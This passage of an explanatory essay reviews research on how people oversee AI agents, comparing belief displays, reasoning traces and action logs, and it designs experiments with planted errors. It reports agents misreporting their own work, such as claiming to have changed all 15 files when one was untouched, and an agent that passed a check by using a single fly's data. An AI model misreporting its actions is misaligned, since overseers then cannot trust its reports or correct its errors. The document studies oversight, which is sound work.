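In fact, nobody did. The way the researchers assigned tasks may have affected who could succeed. If so, we can learn little about either interface from the equal totals.

### Ticks that repeat the agent's mistakes

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, comes closer to testing a display of the agent's own beliefs. It reports three experiments with Magentic-UI, a web agent that shows users a running account of its reasoning and actions alongside screenshots. Each experiment had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

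In the first experiment, people used the agent as it was. One participant ordered a pizza with two side dishes. According to the log, the agent had added three items to the cart, and the participant believed this, but the cart in the browser held only two. In another task, participants used the agent to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed. A display reading "Youth price: estimated, not found on the website" might have alerted the others.

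The second experiment compared ways of summarising a finished task. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, while a "specification" listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, people recognised this 39% of the time with the flowchart and 65% with the specification. Those who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. These results are some evidence for showing what an agent believes instead of what it did, but each summary came with different tasks, which may explain the difference.

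In the final experiment, the researchers compared the full reasoning and action trace with the same trace plus a specification. Each requirement in the specification had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, with links to the relevant text and screenshots. Participants judged four answers with each version, two of them wrong, and could use a browser to check.

The researchers prepared the ticks by hand to match the agent's own account. The ticks therefore showed the agent's stated beliefs, and a requirement got a green tick even if the agent wrongly claimed to have met it.

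| Measure | Trace alone | Trace with specification |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time taken to reject a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Each version received 48 judgements, so the gain in accuracy amounts to two more correct ones. People found errors about 15% faster, but with so few participants, even that may be chance. The rise in confidence among people who were wrong is more worrying, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the conspicuous green ticks contributed to it.

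With only 12 participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. Many of them also used the browser to do the task themselves, which would have reduced any difference between the versions. But the experiment does show a danger in displaying beliefs as verdicts. A tick beside "The price is for a child" encourages the overseer to move on, whereas "Child price: $25, from the tickets page" gives them a reason to check that page.

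### Misreports outside the laboratory

False reports by agents are a familiar complaint among people who use them at work. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts for cases in which an agent handled a task in ways its user didn't expect. They sorted 6,623 such cases into 23 categories. The agent misreported what it had done in 10.3% of cases and the state of its environment in 3.2%. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged but reported otherwise.

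A post can't show whether an agent was mistaken or had some other reason for its false report, and people are more likely to post about dramatic failures. The researchers therefore don't treat these percentages as estimates of how common each failure is.

They also asked 73 experienced users to rate written examples of the 23 kinds of failure. The users generally expected the kinds they considered more serious to be harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61), and they rated misreported actions as both serious and hard to notice. The ratings didn't test what people actually notice, but they fit the report of the 15 files, where the user discovered the problem only later.

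When asked how they would respond to misreports, participants tended to propose checking the agent's work themselves. After a different kind of failure, one participant had begun routinely reading the computer's record of changed files instead of trusting the agent's summary. Mittal and colleagues recommend building such checks into interfaces, for example by showing screenshots or short replays from the system itself, so that users don't have to rely on the agent's report.

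But evidence about the final state isn't always enough to reveal an agent's errors. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes a biology laboratory that tested agents on real research tasks. One agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then combined the averages. Instead it used a single fly to represent the group, and its answer passed because that fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average.

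The numbers were acceptable, so a display of observed results would not have revealed the shortcut. The scientists found it only by reviewing how the agent had worked. An action log or reasoning trace would have been more useful here, although a line reading "Flies included: 1" would also have exposed the mistake.

The same laboratory had trouble with labels that were off by one video frame. Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can attach each label to the wrong moment. The program still runs without errors, and the graph looks plausible. A person is unlikely to spot a one-frame shift by eye, but a program could check a few frames whose correct labels are known.

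Passi and Singh argue that designers should show the few cues that let someone recognise a failure in time, rather than everything they can record. They cite a team of five agents that exchanged 7,230 words to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. They also say that an overseer needs time to look and the authority to stop the agent. An employee who must approve 200 actions a day on top of a full workload doesn't have time to check the agent's beliefs and has little reason to try, however good the display is.

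### A belief table for postponing a meeting

A designer could combine these ideas by showing each important belief next to its source and a fresh, independent reading. Suppose an agent is postponing a briefing from Tuesday to Wednesday at 2 p.m. It is 10:45, and the agent is about to book a room and announce the change. The details in this table are invented.

| What the agent believes | Source | Last checked | Fresh reading at 10:45 | Action that depends on it |
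|---|---|---|---|---|
| The calendar now says Wednesday | It clicked Save | Not since saving | Tuesday | Announcing the change |
| Room 4 is free on Wednesday at 2 p.m. | The booking page | 10:20 | Taken | Booking the room |
| Wednesday is still the day people want | The owner's request | 10:15 | New message from a colleague asking for Thursday | Announcing the change |
| "Project team" is the right mailing list | Its name | 10:18 | The list has 140 members | Announcing the change |
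| The owner's flight should stay as it is | The owner's request | 10:15 | Unchanged, leaves on Wednesday at 1 p.m. | Leaving the booking alone |

The first column could come from a written belief summary. The readings in the fourth column should come from a different source, preferably the calendar's server or a newly loaded page, because the agent's open tab may be out of date.

A program can flag the first two rows without understanding meetings. It compares "Wednesday" with "Tuesday" and "free" with "taken", finds that they differ, and holds back the action in the last column. It can also flag a belief whose only source is the agent's own click, or one the agent last checked too long ago.

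How long is too long depends on how quickly the facts change. If changes arrive at random at an average rate of $\lambda$, the chance that at least one has occurred in the time $t$ since the last check is

$$1 - e^{-\lambda t}.$$

If the room's booking changes about once every two hours, there is about a 19% chance that it has changed in the 25 minutes since the agent last checked. If the agent checked five seconds ago, the chance is less than 0.1%. The agent should therefore check again just before it books the room.

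In the third row, a program can detect that a new message has arrived, and a language model can probably work out that the colleague is asking for Thursday. But somebody has to decide whether that request overrides the owner's.

Human review matters most in the last two rows, because the fresh reading doesn't contradict the belief. The mailing list exists and the flight is unchanged. Only someone who knows that the team has nine members would see that a list of 140 must be the wrong one. The owner might also notice that the flight leaves an hour before the new meeting. A verifier that only compared the flight with its preserved value would approve it. A more capable one might detect the clash, but it couldn't determine whether the owner would rather move the flight, miss the briefing or choose Thursday after all.

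The table needn't stay on the screen. The program could accept matching values, have the agent retry a failed save, and interrupt the owner only before the announcement, to show the three rows that need a decision. This would take less of the owner's attention, but it would also hide any error that appears in both the agent's belief and the fresh reading. Before an irreversible action, it would be safer to show every belief that the action depends on, including those that appear to match.

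Developers can also prevent some of these problems before anyone uses the agent. Shao and colleagues wrote a program that searches an agent's code for places where a check is missing, such as a tool that reports success without rereading the screen. In 20 further applications, it found 86 of 112 known faults and raised 64 false alarms. It did worst on faults that depend on several parts of the code or appear only while the agent is running.

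## Measuring whether overseers catch more errors

Researchers could test whether a belief display works better than a reasoning trace or an action log by giving each to a separate group of overseers, showing every group the same mistakes, and counting how many each group catches. None of the experiments described so far does quite this. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues came fairly close, but they compared a trace with the same trace plus a list of requirements.

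### A test with planted errors

Experimenters might record an agent doing hundreds of jobs, such as saving files, booking rooms and sending announcements. In a few jobs they plant an error, for example by making a save fail with only a faint message on the screen. Of these recordings, they keep the ones in which the agent misses the message and carries on as if the file had been saved. They don't plant errors by falsifying the display that shows overseers the agent's beliefs, because the agent's belief would still be right and the overseer would only be catching a faulty display.

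One group of overseers then sees the agent's believed state, another sees its reasoning trace, a third sees its action log, and a fourth sees both the believed state and the log. All four groups can also open the files and the calendar to check the environment themselves. Every group watches the same recordings, so no group gets an easier set of mistakes. The driving-simulator study was weaker in this respect because it used a different route for each kind of explanation.

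The display should come from a real readout, including its mistakes. Giving an extra group of overseers a hand-corrected display would show how much a perfect readout could add. The planted errors should include bad reasoning from accurate beliefs as well as misperceptions, to test whether overseers relax and miss errors when the displayed beliefs are all correct.

The main result is the share of planted errors that overseers stop before the harm is done. An overseer who notices the wrong mailing list after the email has gone out is too late to count. The experimenters also need the share of sound decisions that overseers stop by mistake, and the time from the first visible sign of an error to the intervention. Average times can mislead, because a display that helps people catch only the easy errors will look fast. It is better to report how many errors each group had caught by each deadline.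 Overseers should also say how sure they are of each judgement. If they are right 70% of the time when they say they are 90% sure, they are overconfident by 20 percentage points.

Testing whether overseers catch more errors when they can see an agent's beliefs takes a lot of people. If 2% of decisions contain an error, someone who reviews 50 decisions sees one error on average. Experimenters need about 42 planted errors per group, or 168 people across four groups, to have an 80% chance of telling a 30% catch rate from a 60% one. They need about 360 errors per group to tell 30% from 40%. The number of people required may be one reason why nobody seems to have run such a test.

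### Rare errors are easier to miss

Planting an error in every second decision would probably make the catch rate much too high, though it would make the experiment cheaper. In an artificial baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the share of targets that people missed was four times as high when 1% of bags contained one as when 50% did. Untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of images or fewer, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Training doesn't remove the problem. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, the effect also occurs in radiologists and airport security staff, and drivers are less likely to notice road hazards when hazards are rare.

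Real targets can be rarer still. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports a rate of three or four cancers per 1,000 women in North American breast screening. Most of this evidence comes from people searching still images, which is a different task from comparing a display with a calendar. But an overseer of a good agent is also looking for errors that rarely occur.

Researchers have offered at least two explanations for the low-prevalence effect, which suggest different remedies. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in a meta-analysis titled *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, treat it as a shift in people's criterion, the amount of evidence they need before they say a target is present. If that is the cause, rewarding overseers for speaking up when in doubt might help. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed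 due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people with targets in either 10% or 50% of searches and attribute the effect to drifting attention. A better display won't help an overseer whose mind is wandering unless something makes them look at it.

The evidence is discouraging on whether employers can keep overseers alert by planting errors in their everyday work. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known targets did not improve detection over having two people check each image. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of improving the search for rare targets. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms.

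A realistic test also has to last long enough for habits to form. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe "approval fatigue", in which people who keep approving an agent's requests stop examining them closely. A 20-minute session would probably be too short to reveal this effect.

### More catches or just more stops?

In an invented example, an agent makes 1,000 decisions, and 20 of them rest on a misperception. Without a display of the agent's beliefs, the overseer catches 30% of those 20 and wrongly stops 1% of the other 980. With the display, the overseer catches 60% and wrongly stops 5%.

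| | Without the display | With the display |
|---|---|---|
| Misperceptions caught, out of 20 | 6 | 12 |
| Sound decisions stopped, out of 980 | about 10 | 49 |
| Share of stops that were justified | 38% | 20% |
| $d'$ | 1.80 | 1.90 |

Catches have doubled, but the result for $d'$ in the last row is less impressive. $d'$ ("d-prime") is a measure from signal detection theory, which separates how well someone can tell two things apart from how readily they say "yes". The theory assumes that every decision arouses some suspicion in the overseer, that bad decisions arouse more on average, and that the overseer stops the agent whenever suspicion passes a threshold. $d'$ is the distance between the average suspicion for bad decisions and for sound ones, in standard deviations. An overseer who can't tell them apart has a $d'$ of zero.

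If $H$ is the share of bad decisions that the overseer stops and $F$ is the share of sound ones, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Without the display this gives $-0.524 - (-2.326) \approx 1.80$, and with it $0.253 - (-1.645) \approx 1.90$. The overseer has become only slightly better at telling good decisions from bad. Most of the gain comes from a lower threshold.

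Had the overseer been more cautious without the display, with a $d'$ of 1.80 and false stops at 5%, they would have caught about 56% of the errors, or 11 of the 20. So roughly five of the six extra catches come from greater readiness to intervene, and less than one comes from the information on the display.

An experiment could separate the two by adding a group that gets no display but is told to stop the agent whenever in doubt. Overseers could also rate their suspicion of every decision from 1 to 6, which would let the researchers calculate how many errors each group would have caught at the same rate of false stops. Either way, they would need far more than 20 errors. With 20, the standard error of the difference in $d'$ is about 0.43, more than four times the difference itself.

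Displays can change how readily people respond. The Psychonomic Society's *Transparency in AI-assisted systems impacts human decisions* describes a study in which people looked for cancers with the help of an AI system. Telling them how accurate the system was made them worse at the task and more inclined to say a cancer was present.

A lower threshold may still be well worth having. In the invented example, six extra catches cost about 39 extra false stops, or 6.5 for each catch. If a missed error costs $L$ and a false stop costs $s$, the trade pays when

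$$L > 6.5s.$$

For an agent about to delete someone's photographs, a false stop might mean a minute spent looking at the backup drive, and thirty-nine minutes is well worth spending to save six collections. On a motorway, the same trade might be terrible, because a needless emergency stop could itself cause a crash. A gentler response would help in both cases, since $s$ is much smaller if the overseer can pause the agent and look than if they have to cancel the whole job.

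The trade-off may also get worse over time. An overseer who finds that four out of five stops were unnecessary may become reluctant to stop the agent and go back to requiring stronger evidence of an error. And if a simple instruction would lead overseers to catch most of the additional errors, a designer should ask whether the display is worth adding to that instruction.

### Rated awareness and tested awareness

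Many studies ask people how aware they felt instead of counting the errors they caught. They often use the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), a short questionnaire completed after the task. Brandt and colleagues, for example, relied on self-rated awareness to judge their displays for remote staff. But someone who never noticed an error, such as a pedestrian missing from the display, has no reason to give themselves a low score.

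The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) tests awareness instead. Experimenters freeze the task at unpredictable moments, ask participants what is happening and what will happen next, and compare the answers with the truth. Researchers testing the army's squad robot and the in-car robot at Virginia Tech also paused their simulations to ask questions.

The two methods often disagree. *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a 2026 review of 14 earlier reviews, reports that most studies found no significant correlation between SART and tests such as SAGAT. Self-ratings seem to reflect people's confidence and workload more than their awareness, and people who have just done well tend to rate themselves more highly regardless of what they noticed. SAGAT detected an expected difference between conditions in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 that used it as intended. These figures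 make SAGAT look slightly better than it is, because they assume that the expected differences were real. Much of the favourable evidence also comes from Endsley, who developed the technique.

For a belief display, each freeze should include a pair of questions, such as "Is the rota saved?" and "Does the agent think it is saved?" If the save failed but the agent thinks it worked, only an overseer who answers no and then yes is in a position to catch the error. An overseer who answers yes to both knows what the agent believes but has accepted its mistake, while one who answers no to both knows the save failed but may not step in, because they expect the agent to try again.

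*Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* advises that questions should be clear, relevant and easy to mark as right or wrong, and that asking them at random times works better than saving them for the end. But asking overseers whether the rota is saved strongly hints that they should check, so experimenters should count caught errors in runs where the task is never frozen for questions. Freezing is also hard to arrange in real traffic. The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) avoids it by asking questions while the task continues, but SPAM detected expected differences in only 64% of studies. One review found that it harmed performance or increased workload in six of 15 studies.

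Trust ratings measure error detection even less directly. A good display might lower trust by exposing the agent's mistakes, or raise it because the overseer now feels able to correct them, while a bad display might raise trust by looking competent. In TaskVM's user study, trust rose without clear evidence that people caught more errors. Trust ratings help predict whether people will buy or switch on an agent, but they can't replace a count of the errors overseers catch.

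### Sure of code that was wrong

A programming experiment shows that these measures can differ widely. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained a silent defect that the supplied tests did not detect in two, and contained a visible failure that the tests did detect in the other two. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions. They could read the code, run it with their own examples, edit it or question the agent.

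Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully people think they checked. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly did, such as running extra tests. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the defect.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the solution was correct at 4 or 5 out of 5. They had usually done some checking, as the table shows.

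| How far participants got | Silent-defect tasks |
|---|---|
| All tasks with usable results | 71 |
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without a targeted check. In one task, the code had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, and the agent's version ignored refunds. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge would reveal this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Many participants instead reran an old example or asked the agent to check its own work, so a researcher who only counted their actions would have thought they were diligent.

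In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant never produced any evidence of the defect. A belief display might help these participants by suggesting what to test. For example, they could easily compare the line "Refunds do not change the total" with the task description. The display would help less for the five people who had the evidence and misread it. Dissanayake and colleagues didn't test such a display, so this is speculation.

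People's ratings of their own thoroughness were a better indicator than their confidence of whether they had caught a defect, but only when compared with each person's usual ratings. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught. They also spent longer on tasks where they succeeded. Across all participants, successful tasks took an average of 10.8 minutes and unsuccessful ones 5.8, although fixing a defect also takes time. Gaze and heart-rate data did not reliably distinguish catches from misses.

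Visible failures may have briefly made participants more careful. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people. The paper's other totals imply one more catch after a visible failure than these figures add up to, which could noticeably change the second rate because it covers only 11 tasks. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects before seeing their results halfway through and 51% afterward, though practice may explain part of the increase, and their average confidence barely changed.

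Four of the six tasks contained a defect, so people who work with a mostly reliable agent would probably miss a larger share of defects. The defects also varied in difficulty, with the share of participants who fixed them ranging from 8% to 75%. The main results don't cover needless changes to correct code, so readers can't calculate $d'$ from them.

### Did the intervention help?

Correctly suspecting an error is of little use if the overseer then responds wrongly. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) measure what an intervention achieves by replaying the run. Their agents do back-office work for a simulated shop, such as issuing refunds and booking stock losses. Because the simulation always responds the same way to the same actions, the researchers can restore it to its state just before any action, substitute the overseer's action and let the agent continue.

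The agent might have succeeded on a second try without the overseer's help, so Canale and Soulis also restore the same moment, repeat the agent's original action and let it continue from there. They run each version five times, and the overseer's score is the difference in success rates. When they rewound failed runs to a random step and changed nothing, the agent succeeded in 27.7% of continuations. Without the control, those successes would have counted toward the overseer's score.

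The overseers in this study were AI models. Before each irreversible action, they saw the run up to that point. They could replace one action per run, without knowing how the run would end. Of the 87 runs, 62 had failed and 25 had succeeded.

| AI overseer | Intervened in failing runs | Intervened in sound runs | Gain in success on failing runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 2 of 25 | 45.5 points |
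| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 | 43.5 points |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 25 | 35.5 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 8 of 25 | 32.9 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 | 30.6 points |

The five overseers prevented fewer than half of the failures, although all of them look nearly perfect when judged only by their interventions. False alarms did almost no damage here because the agent usually finished the job anyway, but they would do more harm if an overseer were interrupting a person's work.

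GPT-6.1 Sol's corrections raised success by 45.2 points when it saw an entire failed run and knew that the run had failed, compared with 30.6 points when it watched live. When watching live, it tended to step in early and make the agent read a document or an order, which didn't prevent the agent from making the same mistake later. The other three models that took both tests showed no significant difference, so the gap may be specific to GPT-6.1 Sol. Still, it is a reason for caution about studies in which people review finished work, since the same people might do worse while the agent is running.

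These runs were in some ways easier to judge than ordinary ones. Most were failures, and all the failures came from three weaker agents, while most of the successes came from a stronger agent. An overseer could in theory have recognised the agent's style and intervened on that basis, which would have caused more false alarms on the weaker agents' successful runs than on the stronger agent's. Canale and Soulis found fewer, with false alarms in 8% of the weaker agents' successful runs and 18% of the stronger agent's.

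All five overseers saw the same kind of record, so the study can't show which information helps most. But its method would work well for testing belief displays. Researchers could give some overseers a summary of the agent's beliefs and others its log, then replay what each overseer did. The method would also work for human overseers, in any environment researchers can restore, such as a driving simulator or a copy of a file system.

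### When a clearer model made people worse

More insight into a system may not always help people to spot its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple statistical model. Some saw the model's formula, including the $350,000 it added for each bathroom, while others saw only its prediction. The predictions were identical for everyone, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

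The researchers included an unusual apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, for which the model's price was far too high. In the first, second and fourth experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who couldn't. Seeing the formula helped people predict the model's prices, but not judge when those prices were wrong.

The exception was the third experiment, in which people wrote down their own estimates for all the apartments before they saw the model, and the formula made no difference to how well they corrected the model's mistake. In the fourth, the harm also disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the formula had overloaded people with numbers, so they didn't notice how strange the apartment was. Similar measures would be easy to try with agents.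 The overseer could look at the calendar before reading what the agent believes about it, or a program could flag anything unusual in the agent's inputs.

These experiments are weaker evidence against belief displays than they may seem. Everyone could see the number of bedrooms and bathrooms, and the model had those facts right but reasoned badly from them. The formula is comparable to a display of an agent's reasoning. The experiments therefore suggest that adding reasoning to a screen can distract people from the facts on it, which if anything favours showing the facts alone.

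The experiments give another reason to distrust ratings. In the first, people said they were more confident in the two-feature model with a visible formula than in an eight-feature model without one, but they followed both models' predictions equally closely.

Later work has more often tested related questions than repeated this one. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) asked 796 people to choose the more accurate of two models for pricing Airbnb listings, using charts of which features mattered most. Some of the charts were random. People with random charts chose correctly 54.8% of the time, compared with 50.9% to 61.6% for people with the three kinds of real chart. With one version of the data, the figure for random charts was 60.2%, possibly because people ignored the charts and picked the model with the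 smaller error on the example shown. A test of belief displays could include the same control. If overseers with a plausible but uninformative display catch as many errors as those with the real one, any benefit doesn't come from showing the agent's beliefs.

Skirzynski, Glassman and Ustun (2024), in *On Interpretability and Overreliance*, found that interpretable models can lead people to rely on them too much, even after accounting for people's prior beliefs. Overreliance differed between models that most researchers would call equally interpretable. In a companion experiment, *What do we even know about interpretability?*, Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman showed people the same model either as a set of logical rules or as a logically equivalent points score. People relied more on the score and made more serious errors with it.

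It would be hard to settle with a single experiment whether belief displays or reasoning traces help overseers catch more errors. If overseers caught more errors with a belief display, it might simply have had the better layout. Researchers would need to test at least two reasonable designs of each, and ideally people who favour traces would design the traces.
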